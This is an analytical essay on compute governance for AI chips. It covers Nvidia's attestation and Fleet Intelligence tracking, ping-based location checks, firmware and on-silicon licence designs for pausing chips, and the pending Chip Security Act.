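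Because each chip has its own key, a smuggler who extracts one gains cover for only that chip. The work must be repeated for every other chip, so with tens of thousands of diverted chips, whether the method is worth using depends on the cost per chip. This protection disappears if the attacker finds a firmware flaw that exposes the keys of a whole product line.

### From a fused key to a signed report

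With remote attestation, the signed reply also covers the chip's firmware. In the usual design, each step relies on the one before.

At the factory, the manufacturer sets one-time switches in the silicon, called fuses. Some encode the chip's secret identity key. The chip also holds the public half of the manufacturer's firmware signing key. When the chip powers on, it runs a short program built permanently into the silicon. That program checks the signature on the first piece of firmware and runs it only if the signature is valid. The first piece checks the next in the same way, and so on until the chip is ready for work. Engineers call this secure boot.

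The chip also takes measurements along the way. Each measurement is a hash, a fixed-length number computed from a file so that changing any part of the file gives a completely different number. When an outsider asks for a report, the chip signs its measurements together with a fresh random number from the outsider. The outsider then compares the measurements with those the genuine firmware should produce.

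In Nvidia's version of attestation, software on the server collects measurements from the GPU, which signs them using certificates on the device. These certificates lead back to Nvidia's root of trust, the master credential used to verify all the others. The software sends the signed measurements over a secure channel to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service. The service compares them with a file of expected values, which Nvidia generates each time it builds a version of the GPU's start-up firmware, and returns a pass or a fail.

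Nvidia sells attestation as part of confidential computing, which protects data while a rented machine is processing it. Attestation gives a customer, such as a bank, proof that the GPUs it rents are genuine and their firmware is unaltered. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that location checks would extend this system through a software update. AI Frontiers reaches a similar conclusion, because the chips already have the hardware they need to communicate. It quotes Petrie, a former Intel firmware engineer, who doesn't think the update would take Nvidia much work.

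Attestation also makes location checks more reliable. A timed reply is only as trustworthy as the code that signs it, and attestation lets the server confirm that this code is the manufacturer's own.

A passing report shows only that the firmware is the version Nvidia intended. The firmware may still have flaws, and the report doesn't identify the customer or the model being trained. The process also depends on Nvidia at every step, which makes the key, writes and signs the firmware, publishes the expected values and runs the service that checks reports against them. This is no problem for a bank that already trusts Nvidia, but a pass issued by Nvidia gives little reassurance to a government that doubts the company's independence from Washington.

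### The firmware signing key

Firmware runs a chip's internal controllers, which manage things such as power limits, clock speed and memory. To update it, Nvidia signs and publishes a new version, the data-centre operator downloads and installs it, and the chip checks the signature and runs the new code from its next restart.

Location checks, attestation and usage reports only produce information. The manufacturer's signing key is the strongest control anyone already has over AI chips, because a chip runs only firmware signed with it. By signing new firmware, the manufacturer can change what a whole product line does without modifying the hardware.

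When Nvidia launched the RTX 3060 gaming card in 2021, it used software to roughly halve the card's speed at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum, without slowing games. Within weeks it accidentally undid the restriction by releasing a test driver without it. A manufacturer can therefore limit one use of an ordinary chip, but a mistaken software release can remove the limit.

Nvidia's signing key limits which firmware a chip can run, but the chip keeps its current version until the owner chooses to install another. Nvidia can put pressure on owners to update by fixing security flaws only in new versions, by requiring recent firmware for new software, or by making new firmware block a return to older versions. An owner who doesn't need the improvements can ignore this pressure. Attestation gives the company slightly more influence, because Nvidia can see which of the chips that report to it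 have not updated.

In December 2025 Nvidia told Reuters that no feature in its GPUs allows Nvidia or a remote actor to disable them, and added, "There is no kill switch." That is consistent with everything described here. But Nvidia could still sign new firmware containing such a switch, which would take effect on the chips whose owners installed it. They might not notice, because Nvidia doesn't publish the source code for most of its firmware. The denial covers the current firmware, while buyers' worries about later versions are about who controls the key that signs them.

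Anyone who stole the firmware signing key would have the same power. In 2022 hackers stole two of Nvidia's certificates for signing Windows software, and other criminals soon used them to make malicious programs look legitimate. The firmware signing key would be far more valuable, because a thief could use it to remove checks from every chip of the affected models they could obtain. A stolen device identity key helps to disguise only one chip. The manufacturer might not be able to repair the damage from a stolen firmware key, since the public half of the key is built into chips it has already sold.

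### What Nvidia's own software reports

Nvidia has built most of these features into a product called Fleet Intelligence. The Star's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025), a Reuters report, describes it as optional software that customers install themselves. It would use the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers to give a rough idea of a chip's location, about as precisely as other internet services can. That sounds more like an estimate than a strict bound, so it would probably identify an honest customer's country but be easier to mislead than a carefully built landmark network.

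Nvidia announced the software that month as an opt-in service for monitoring large groups of GPUs. Its stated purpose was commercial. Operators want to know which chips are overheating, sitting idle or about to fail. The general release followed in May 2026, free of charge. A small program, the agent, runs on each server and sends readings to a cloud service that Nvidia operates. The readings include:

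- power draw and temperature
- how busy each chip is, and how much of its memory bandwidth it uses
- the state of the links between chips
- errors, and the versions of drivers and other software
- the result of the daily attestation check

The agent is open source, so customers can see what it collects, and read-only, so it cannot change the machine's settings. Operators can view the collected data on a dashboard, and Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* gives a default storage period of 365 days. Nvidia hosts the service and also gathers anonymous data about faults from all its customers. BIS has no direct feed, but an operator can download a report and give it to the agency.

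The dashboard also groups machines in the same data centre, state or country into "compute zones". The operator assigns machines to these zones by hand, so the accuracy of these labels depends on the operator's honesty. An auditor who wants evidence of a machine's location needs the timing data.

Usage reports are the least developed of the features for regulatory use. The readings don't include a model's name or training data, but they give some indication of the kind of work. Thousands of chips that run close to full power for weeks while exchanging heavy traffic are quite likely training a large model. One can roughly estimate its size from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. The estimate can be much too high, because the usual measure of GPU use is the share of time in which the chip was doing anything at all, and a chip can be busy all day while doing much less arithmetic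 than it could.

IAPS suggests a cruder use of location data for the same purpose. If many chips report from one area, regulators could suspect a training cluster there. A US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required companies to report clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second, which is about 100,000 H100s. A cluster of that size would stand out in the location data if its owner left it connected, while a few hundred chips moved one by one would not.

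In November 2026 Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, citing Bloomberg, reported that computing providers in the region had to register with Fleet Intelligence, which had been optional, to become official Nvidia cloud partners. On 30 November Nvidia said it would require the software for all "neocloud" providers (newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. It described the tool as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. Nvidia gave no start date, according to Voltgrid News.

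Within a year, and before Congress had made it compulsory, a feature that customers could decline became a condition of doing business for some of them. Supporters of the stepping-stone view can take this as a sign that control features spread once they exist, but it equally supports a foreign buyer's suspicion that any optional feature will later become compulsory. Some sellers don't mind. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes an executive at a server company with customers in Malaysia who would gladly promise to install the feature if that helped them get approval for GPUs.

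The software still covers relatively few chips. Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, about a tenth of the number the company legally delivered to China in 2024. The requirement also leaves out data centres in the United States, which hold much of the world's AI computing power.

Fleet Intelligence monitors Nvidia's Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but performs attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Hopper, the oldest of the three, includes the H100 and the H200, and BIS may now license the H200 for export to China. For Hopper chips, the software can report that a machine is hot or busy but can't provide signed proof that the firmware is genuine. Nvidia told Reuters in 2025 that it was examining options for the older generations.

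### What location checks cost and catch

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, is the most thorough comparison of location checks. It covers five kinds of method: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. Geolocation includes satellite positioning, estimating a chip's location from the networks it connects to, and ping-based checks.

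CSET judged each method on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria. The other methods all fell short on security, and some also on accuracy or verifiability. Avellar and Grunewald use a less strict standard, and their list of near-term checks includes video walkthroughs. The two lists serve somewhat different purposes, since a weak check that BIS can start next month may be worth having while engineers build a stronger one. Fleet Intelligence began as an inventory management tool, a type of method that CSET ranks below ping-based checks, so its value for enforcement depends a lot on how well Nvidia's timing function resists a dishonest operator.

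The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated how many diverted chips each method would detect per dollar. Physical inspections did not detect more chips per dollar than ping-based checks in any scenario, Feldgoise said in his interview with Tavenner. This makes sense because inspectors have to travel to each site and return later, whereas a network of servers costs about the same to run whether it checks ten thousand chips or a million.

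A result that holds in every scenario still depends on what the scenarios allowed for. If none of them included smugglers who could reliably defeat the ping check, or keep their chips offline and pass as ordinary customers who don't respond, the comparison's assumptions would favour servers. The result also shows only which method is more cost-effective, and that method may still not be worth its cost.

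CSET expects location checks to generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, and it calls the cost of the checks "feasible but non-trivial". It also thinks they have serious shortcomings that have received too little attention, and Feldgoise said nobody can know exactly how much smuggling the added costs would deter. IAPS was more optimistic in 2024, estimating that a software-only scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. That figure probably describes a minimal system, without the staff needed to follow up thousands of leads.

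CSET therefore wants physical inspections as well, to investigate leads from the servers. Nvidia has said it will keep making its own visits to customers after shipment. An inspector on site can also catch some of what the timing check misses, such as a chip that has moved across town.

The researchers recommend that BIS first let companies use any method that meets the four criteria, then decide after a testing period whether to require a particular one. They also say a single body, which could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party, should know where each chip is meant to be, even after several resales, because otherwise each seller can blame the next. To avoid conflicts of interest, they recommend that a third party certified by BIS operate the landmark and reporting servers. Nvidia now runs its own servers, and if it reported diversion, it would be reporting on its own customers.

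### What the chip and its maker then possess

The table below shows where the parts would be if all of these features were in use. The last column is a judgement about what chipmakers would have built anyway for commercial reasons.

| Item | Where it sits | Who controls it | Likely without export enforcement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device identity key | Inside each chip | Nobody after manufacture, unless someone extracts it | Yes |
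| List of matching public keys | Manufacturer's records | Manufacturer | Yes |
| Public half of the firmware signing key, and the code that checks signatures | Inside each chip | Permanent after manufacture | Yes |
| Secret half of the firmware signing key | Manufacturer's vaults | Manufacturer | Yes |
| Expected firmware measurements and the service that compares them | Manufacturer's servers | Manufacturer | Yes |
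| Usage readings | Owner's servers and Nvidia's cloud service | Owner and manufacturer | Yes |
| Code for timed replies | Chip firmware and the owner's servers | Manufacturer | Probably not |
| Landmark servers | Data centres near the chips | Nvidia today; a certified third party under CSET's plan | Probably not |
| Register of where each chip should be | Undecided | BIS, the chip designers or a third party | Only in part |

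Export enforcement mainly adds the timing code, the landmark servers and the register, which are all used to find chips. It may do more for a pause by requiring chips to stay in regular contact with outside servers. Without a location-check requirement, a cloud company in Malaysia could run its GPUs for years without contacting the manufacturer's servers. If the company has to prove the GPUs' location regularly, it needs a working connection between each machine and an outside server, and staff to maintain it.

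## What a periodic licence needs that tracking does not supply

A tracked chip that stops replying keeps computing while someone looks for it, whereas a chip with a periodic licence eventually shuts down if its owner cuts off outside contact. The licensed chip has to check signatures from outside, measure time or usage in a way its owner can't falsify, and stop when the authorization runs out. The regular contact that location checks require would make licences easier to deliver, but it would not make a chip stop.

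### Why the authorization has to expire

The simplest remote off-switch would be a signed "stop" message, but the chip's owner controls the cables and can block it. Blocking does not defeat a licence with a time limit, because a chip that receives no new licence shuts down when the old one expires. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) therefore conclude in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that such a licence is the only reliable kind of remote off-switch. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* gives the same reason with smuggled chips in mind, since nobody may know where they are or be able to reach them.

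Licences can work without a live connection. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, an operator could carry them into an isolated data centre on a physical drive. A military site with no internet link could therefore still be subject to a pause.

The drawback is that accidents now stop honest owners' chips. A cut cable or a failure at the signing office has the same effect as a deliberate pause, and if someone destroyed every copy of the signing key, the chips would stop permanently. *Embedded Off-Switches* recommends keeping encrypted backups of the key in several places and making licences last for days, long enough to repair a connection or send licences another way.

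Longer licences also slow down a pause. If licences last a week, some chips may run for a week after the signers stop issuing them, and for longer if their owners have saved spare licences. This delay hardly matters for a pause meant to last a year or two, but it could matter a lot in the other situation Buterin describes in *d/acc*, where people are trying to stop a runaway system in a fast-moving fight.

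### A licence in firmware

Petrie (2024) worked out the simplest version in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*. Each licence is a small signed file that contains the ID of one chip, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles. The paper's example allows 10^15 cycles, which would last just under a week on a chip like the H100, which runs at about 1.7 billion cycles a second.

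After a secure boot, the chip follows these steps:

1. The firmware looks in the chip's permanent memory for an unused licence.
2. It checks that the chip ID matches, that the licence number is higher than any the chip has used, that the allowance is a sensible number, and that the signature matches the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware.
3. If the licence passes, the firmware records its number and adds the allowance to a meter.
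4. The meter counts down with every clock cycle. At zero the chip halts and the firmware returns to the first step.

Without a valid licence, the chip displays an error message and does no computation until somebody supplies one. Petrie chose to measure licensed use in clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and because the aim is only to switch chips on or off, so the firmware needn't know what a chip is computing. The owner loses any unused licensed cycles when the chip powers down.

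A chip could also slow down instead of halting. Ansari describes a design from the RAND Corporation, a US research organization, in which an expired licence cuts a GPU to 1% of its performance. Intel already uses licences commercially to unlock features on its server processors. An operator could still save work in progress on a slowed chip, and Buterin's most severe proposal would also cut world compute to 1%. However, if licences covered 90% of the world's compute, slowing those chips to 1% would cut the total by only 89%.

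Petrie's design depends on the chip running firmware that includes the licence check. Secure boot doesn't ensure this, because it accepts any version the manufacturer signed, including those from before the check existed. The design therefore also needs rollback protection, in which the chip stores a minimum version number that can only go up and refuses to start anything older. On chips already in use, somebody has to install the new firmware and raise that number. The regulator would then want an attestation report showing that this had happened, which may mean adding the number to the report.

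Later releases bring a similar risk. If the manufacturer signs a version with a flaw that lets owners skip the licence check, anyone who has that version can keep it and refuse the fix. Owners also have little reason to install the first version that requires a licence. Petrie suggests making installation compulsory, or tying it to the warranty or to easier approval of future chip purchases.

The chip also has to remember which licences it has used. If that record is in ordinary flash memory, an owner can copy the memory, use a licence, restore the old copy and use the licence again. Fuses would prevent this because nobody can reset them, but Petrie guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. Marking off one licence a week for five years would take 260 fuses. With 100 spare fuses, each licence would have to last about 18 days to cover the same period, and longer licences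 would delay a pause.

Petrie's alternative does not require the chip to store a record of past licences. When the chip starts up, it produces a request containing a random number, and it accepts only a licence that answers that request.

The H100's product brief mentions secure boot and rollback protection, so Petrie infers that the chip has all the most important security features, though not necessarily enough spare secure memory. He roughly estimates that a proof of concept would take three months to develop and a sturdier version six. He thinks the job is probably simpler than Nvidia's 2021 limit on cryptocurrency mining, because the firmware doesn't have to distinguish between kinds of work. He made these estimates for a design on paper, without access to Nvidia's internal documents.

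Physical attack is the main weakness. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes the most common method, voltage glitching. The attacker installs altered firmware and disturbs the chip's power supply as it checks the signature, which can make a failed check pass. Repeating the check several times makes this harder. Petrie's main counterargument is that such attacks may need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. This argument is reasonable for smugglers, who have to make a profit, but much less so for a government that has a thousand engineers and wants to use its own data centres again. Al Ramiah and colleagues, who favour licences as part of a pause, rate the firmware version low on resistance to tampering.

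### Thousands of checks on one chip

*Embedded Off-Switches*, which Petrie published a year later, deals with glitching by repeating the check all over the chip. It proposes thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, each of which works independently of the others. A block goes through the following cycle:

1. It generates a nonce, a random number for one-time use, from the unpredictable timing of a small circuit called a ring oscillator.
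2. The chip sends the nonce out, usually through its owner, to whoever authorizes use.
3. The authorizer signs a licence for that nonce and sends it back.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key wired permanently into the silicon, and adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance.

The allowance is zero whenever the chip powers on and falls by one with each operation. At zero, the block stops doing some small job that the chip depends on, such as sending data left if the first digit of its address is 0 and right if it is 1. The chip still has power, but its results are useless.

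An attacker has to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic beside them, whereas a single vulnerability can be enough to defeat ordinary firmware. The most common machines for editing finished circuits are also too coarse for the finest features on current AI chips. The main design stores no secret keys for an attacker to extract.

The circuits are small enough that the space they take up is unlikely to be the obstacle. Checking a signature takes about 9,000 logic gates, or roughly 40,000 transistors, and the random-number generator can take as few as 70. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million transistors, about 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. The paper gives no price, but Petrie and Aarne guess that AI developers would ordinarily accept a 1–2% increase in cost for such features, and 5% if a regulation required it.

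Reliability might be more of a problem. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of a fault that jammed it shut, about 1% of chips with 10,000 blocks would contain a jammed one. According to the paper, the industry's normal component testing should control this, which seems plausible, since chips already contain billions of parts that have to work. But a jammed block would leave the buyer with a dead chip because of a feature they probably didn't want.

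Petrie aims to stop someone from unlocking 10,000 chips or more. The main adversary is a secret project outside government with a budget of about $1 billion, and Petrie treats a government openly attacking its own chips as the more ambitious case. Two of the dangers the paper lists arise in design and manufacturing, where a chip might be left with data routes that no block guards, or an insider might add a back door. The remedies are to audit the layout and take apart a sample of finished chips.

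One worry is that a check fixed in silicon can't be changed if its cryptography fails. A chip can reduce this risk by mixing signature schemes, including ones meant to resist quantum computers, and some blocks could do without signatures altogether. In one design, each block stores 10,000 secret random bits that the authorizer also knows. Each request names 50 of them, and the licence has to supply their values. After 100 licences, about five years' worth, at most half of the bits would have leaked, so an attacker would typically have to guess about 25 of the next 50. That would take around 33 million guesses, or roughly a year at one per second.

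*Embedded Off-Switches* reports no test chip. Ansari's April 2026 survey of 20 governance mechanisms still classed hardware off-switches as technically plausible but without a working prototype. It rated software-based location checks as near-term, requiring engineering work but no fundamental research.

### Licences for some uses only

Both of Petrie's designs switch the whole chip on or off. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues propose finer control through "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees". A small extra computer, the guarantee processor, would sit in a sealed enclosure with the AI chip and monitor all the data and instructions going in and out. Authorities could then require a licence for any use, for training runs above a certain size, or for one particular run.

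Regular updates could work much like licences. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the guarantee processor might block the chip unless the owner installs new firmware every three months or so. Whoever signs those updates could pause the chips by withholding them, even if nobody designed the system for that purpose.

They also propose a baseline ruleset, a list of things a chip may always do even after its licence has expired. They compare it to a bill of rights. It could cover two sorts of work:

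- **Small clusters.** The chips would verify that their connection to the outside was too slow for them to join a larger system.
- **Approved workloads.** Authorities would sign a particular program as safe, for instance a certain model running with certain safeguards, and any chip could run it for good.

If authorities approved the most popular models, most chips that only run finished models might never need a licence. A hospital could then keep using its diagnostic software during a pause, which addresses much of the objection to letting any one of three bodies stop everything.

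But the approvals would be hard to take back. Nobody could reliably force owners to update the baseline, so a loophole in it would stay open. People might also approve a model before discovering what it can do. A government that could approve its own workloads could also exempt itself from a pause.

A generous baseline also conflicts with Buterin's goal of cutting compute by 90 to 99%. If approved models used half of the world's AI compute, a pause could remove at most the other half. That would be enough if the aim was to stop anyone from training a more capable model, but not if the danger came from a system already in use, which might well be on the approved list.

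*Mechanisms to Verify* suggests that an authority could renew a chip's licence only if the chip had reported its location or activity. A failed location check would then be a reason to shut the chip down. This is probably the easiest way for export enforcement to lead to licences, since officials whose investigations stall would have an obvious reason to want it.

Petrie and colleagues also describe a voluntary version, in which an owner commits chips to a set of rules for a fixed period and can't withdraw early, while others can check that the commitment is in force. Two rival governments could use this to pause together without an outside signer. To avoid trusting each other all at once, they could take turns locking small batches, each going ahead only after seeing the other lock its batch.

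### What tracking leaves out

The table compares what a pause would need with what a chip would have once location checks, attestation and usage reports were in place. "New silicon" includes separate security hardware as well as changes to the AI chip itself.

| Item | With tracking in place | Still needed for a pause | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device identity key | In each chip | Nothing | Present |
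| Key for checking outside signatures | The manufacturer's public key, for firmware | The signers' public keys and a check that uses them | Extendable by firmware; new silicon if the manufacturer must not be able to change them |
| Secure counter | Performance counters and a firmware version number | A meter and a record of used licences that the owner can't reset | Extendable by firmware, if enough fuses are free |
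| Trusted clock | The landmark server does the timing | A date that the owner can't turn back | New silicon, or firmware plus an outside time service |
| Tamper resistance | Enough to make stealing keys slow and costly | A chip that disables itself before an attacker gets past the lock | New silicon |
| Failure that stops the chip | None | A halt or severe slowdown when the licence runs out | Extendable by firmware; new silicon against a capable attacker |
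| Issuing service | Servers that identify chips and record their locations | A body that decides and signs | Servers extendable by software; no such body exists |

The biggest gap is in tamper resistance. Petrie and Aarne argue that visible traces of tampering are enough for verifying past use, because a cheat who expects an inspector to find a broken seal has a reason not to break it. But an owner who has decided to openly break a promise about future use doesn't mind leaving traces, so the enclosure has to detect the attack and destroy the chip's ability to work before the attacker gets through.

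Such enclosures exist for small security devices. Four products, sold by IBM and Private Machines, had the highest rating under the main US standard when Petrie and Aarne wrote. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, although someone broke an older IBM device. An enclosure for an AI chip would also have to let out hundreds of watts of heat without giving an attacker a way in.

Ansari argues for a lower standard, in which governance hardware only needs to make tampering evident, as nuclear inspectors' methods do. That could well be enough for a treaty whose members would react strongly to signs of tampering, but it would not be enough for Buterin's lock, which is meant to restrain militaries too.

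A periodic licence needs a key for checking signatures, and the key's location determines who can replace it. In the firmware design, the key is part of a file that the manufacturer signs, so the manufacturer could issue a new file with a different regulator's key or with no licence check at all. *Embedded Off-Switches* proposes wiring the key into the silicon, which prevents this, but then nobody can replace a signer whose key has leaked or whose government has left the agreement.

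The chip's existing performance counters may also be of limited use for metering. Ansari considers adapting them the cheapest option but the weakest against a hostile owner, because they were built for debugging and firmware can access them.

Some of the new hardware might not have to wait for a new AI chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest replacing a part that operators can already swap, such as the network card that links a server to the rest of a cluster. Amazon already uses its own network cards in some of its Nvidia systems. A card that checked licences could block the traffic that a large training run needs, although chips within a single server might still work together. The owner could also try to remove the card, so it would need its own enclosure.

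The issuing service would need little new equipment. Petrie thinks manufacturers could deliver licences from their existing servers but shouldn't decide who gets one, since refusing a customer is bad publicity. Tracking would also supply a list of chips and their owners, which is essential if each chip needs its own licence but unnecessary if one licence works on all of them.

### One chip or every chip

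The device-specific licences that suit export enforcement and the device-independent ones that Buterin wants could both use the same signature-checking circuit.

Suppose three owners have one chip each. Chip 101 belongs to a cloud company in Texas, chip 202 to a data centre in Malaysia that officials suspect of smuggling, and chip 303 to a military laboratory run by one of the signers' governments. Every week, each chip checks for a validly signed message that applies to it and runs for another week if it finds one.

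| What the signers release for week 40 | Texas | Malaysia | Military laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Chip 101, week 40" and "Chip 303, week 40" | Runs | Stops | Runs |
| "All chips, week 40" | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Nothing | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| Only "Chip 303, week 40", sent privately | Stops | Stops | Runs |

Device-specific licences let the signers enforce export rules, as in the top row, or pause everyone by signing nothing. They also let a government announce a pause while keeping its own laboratory running, as in the bottom row, and other countries would have trouble finding out. Petrie and colleagues point out that an authority can easily prove it has issued a licence, since the licence itself is the proof, but that it is harder to prove it has not issued one.

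With device-independent licences, the signers can only choose between the two middle rows. They can't stop the Malaysian data centre alone, because its owner can copy the message from the company in Texas. If they send the message only to the military laboratory, a single leak would let every chip in the world run. Buterin's optional proof of publication would also make a private message useless.

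Buterin's universal licence works only if the chips reject any licence that names a single chip. If they accepted both kinds, the signers could announce a pause and still privately send one laboratory a licence for its chips. So Buterin's chips would have to lack the function that makes licences useful for export enforcement. In firmware, the two systems differ by little more than one comparison of ID numbers. An update could convert either system into the other, so the guarantee that a pause applies to everyone depends on who can sign the updates.

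Stopping the reuse of old licences is harder. Petrie's random numbers do this well, but they also make every licence device-specific, because each chip or block needs an answer to its own number. One message can't answer every number, so the embedded design, the sturdier of Petrie's two, can't in its current form provide the all-or-nothing pause that Buterin wants.

A shared message has to rely on the date, so the chip needs a trustworthy way to know it. If chips only remember the number of the last week they used and accept any higher number, a chip stored in a warehouse for two years could start at week 1, work through the published archive, and compute for two years during the pause. Power cuts cause another problem. If a restarted chip rejects the week 40 message because it has already used it, one power cut stops an honest owner until week 41. If the chip accepts the message again, a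 dishonest owner can restart it every six days and never need the week 41 message.

A clock inside the chip would solve both problems if the owner couldn't reset it and it kept running without outside power. Neither of Petrie's designs has a clock that keeps track of the date, but Petrie and Aarne list a reliable real-time clock among the things a guarantee processor should have.

The landmark servers that check locations could perhaps supply the date. The chip would send a fresh random number, and the server would sign it together with the current date. But if the server can identify the chip, the signers could refuse to answer it and so again single out one owner. Petrie and colleagues discuss the same danger for chips that have to verify their location in order to run. They suggest making the chip's messages anonymous and letting it use landmarks run by several states. Both ideas could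 work for a time service, but a landmark that tracks exports has to identify each chip. The same servers could do both jobs only if they kept the two kinds of request separate.

In other ways a shared licence is simpler. For a million chips with 10,000 blocks each, the embedded design would need ten billion signatures per renewal. Renewing daily would take about 116,000 signatures a second and would keep the signing keys in constant use. Buterin's scheme needs three signatures a week, so the keys could stay locked away in between. If the chips had their own clocks, a shared licence would also require no data to leave the building. The embedded design sends out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers per chip, which may worry the operators of isolated data centres, according to the paper.

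Some sensible precautions for an export system would undermine a universal pause. *Embedded Off-Switches* recommends different signing keys for different batches of chips, so that a thief who steals one key can unlock only part of the supply. But if one batch went mostly to one country, the signers could pause that country alone. Blocks that store secret bits would also tie licences to individual chips, because each block's secrets must be unique. If every chip held the same secrets, an attacker who opened one chip could forge licences for all of them. A device-independent licence therefore has to use public-key signatures, with the same public keys in every chip, and guard against key theft by requiring several signers.

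## What the Chip Security Act would set up and what it rules out

Petrie thinks engineers could build a firmware licence within months, so whether exported chips ever carry one depends largely on who can legally require it. The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department, which includes BIS, new powers over exported AI chips. The first version of the bill, from May 2025, would have required Commerce to study ways of changing how smuggled chips work. A version from June 2026 drops that study and adds a clause about kill switches that is weaker than it looks.

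### Where the bill stands

In May 2025, Representative Bill Huizenga and Senator Tom Cotton introduced near-identical bills, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* and the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025). The Senate bill differed mainly by giving the Secretary of Defense a role in the later studies. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten bill 42–0 on 26 March 2026. In June, Huizenga offered a further revision, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), for the fiscal 2027 National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill.

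The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defence bill by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). The chip bill was still part of the negotiations over a joint text in November. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the first time (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed. The same package would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict exports of chipmaking equipment.

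On 5 December 2026 the Chip Security Act was not yet law, but it probably soon would be, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. Individual measures can still be dropped from the bill at the end, as a similar chip measure was last year after Nvidia lobbied against it.

Negotiators were expected to release the final text within days. They may have changed the June wording, though Faisal's summary of the bill fits that wording well. In his summary, Commerce would require location tracking or inventory monitoring.

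### From location checks to a menu

The May 2025 and June 2026 texts differ a good deal:

| | May 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first requirement | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| What an exported chip needs | Location verification | Any mechanism that reliably shows whether the chip has been diverted to a destination of concern |
| Reports of diversion or tampering | Compulsory | At Commerce's choice |
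| What a later study must examine | Tampering, workload verification, and ways to change how illicitly acquired chips work | Tampering |
| Stronger mechanisms after the study | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them |
| Record of each chip's location and user | At Commerce's choice | At Commerce's choice |
| Waiver | None | Available if foreign chips threaten US competitiveness |
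| Clause on kill switches | None | Commerce is not directed to require them |

The March committee version had already moved to the one-year deadline. Rehman quotes it as making Commerce require mechanisms "to the maximum extent practicable". The June text loosens this, so that the requirement applies only as far as it is consistent with Commerce's own recommendations to Congress. Commerce would therefore have a large say in how much it has to do.

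The June text also gives four examples of an acceptable mechanism:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved destination
- periodic attestations that all the chips are accounted for, from a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another entity that Commerce considers reliable
- ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server, using software or firmware
- any other method that Commerce decides can show with significant confidence that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern

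For these attestations, a company signs a statement, and Commerce has to be satisfied that the company keeps continuous control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. They are unrelated to remote attestation by a chip. An American cloud provider that runs its own data centre in Malaysia could probably meet the requirement with such an attestation, without changing any hardware or firmware.

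Commerce may also set different requirements for different regions and companies. It could require pings from a small reseller in one country and accept yearly paperwork from a large American firm in another. This makes sense for catching smugglers, who are more likely to use the small reseller. It helps much less with a pause, because a chip checked only through paperwork gains no timing code and needs no regular connection to an outside server.

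Rehman also objects that the "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so an owner who knows the date can move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. Nuclear inspectors deal with this problem by arriving with little warning. Commerce could write short-notice visits into its regulations, but the text does not require it to.

If the president signed the June text at the end of December 2026, Commerce would have to send Congress a report on its preferred mechanisms by late July 2027, propose regulations by late September and issue a final rule by the end of that year. The first study of enhanced mechanisms would be due by the end of 2028, and Commerce would then have two years to require any it chose. It would repeat the study annually until 2031, so the last enhanced requirement could come as late as 2033. These are the latest dates allowed, and Rehman wants Commerce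 to move much faster.

Every year Commerce would assess how well foreign AI chips compete with American ones. The waiver would let it suspend any requirement if it found that the mechanisms put an undue burden on US competitiveness, that they were inconsistent with national security, and that its other export powers had not dealt with a large supply of foreign chips outside the rules. Commerce would have to send Congress a quantitative justification 30 days beforehand. The waiver looks hard to use because all three conditions must hold, but Commerce would be most likely to use it when unlocked foreign chips had become a serious alternative.

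### The record of exported chips

Under both texts, Commerce may record each exported chip's location and user but does not have to, which is Rehman's complaint. The May 2025 text would let Commerce request this information only from firms that held an export licence or other authorization. The June 2026 text would let it ask anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding, distributing or exporting a chip that is going abroad. Officials could then follow a chip through a chain of resellers, which is where the alleged smugglers in the 2026 prosecution operated.

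If Commerce used the power fully, the result would be close to the register that CSET recommends and the first stage of Belfield's plan. It would still be a poor fit for a treaty body, because it would leave out chips in the United States and could be hard to share with foreign inspectors. The June text would carry over the confidentiality rules of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind BIS's powers. Those rules generally keep export licensing information from the public unless Commerce finds that releasing it is in the national interest. Showing the record to inspectors would probably require a decision by the Secretary of Commerce or a new law.

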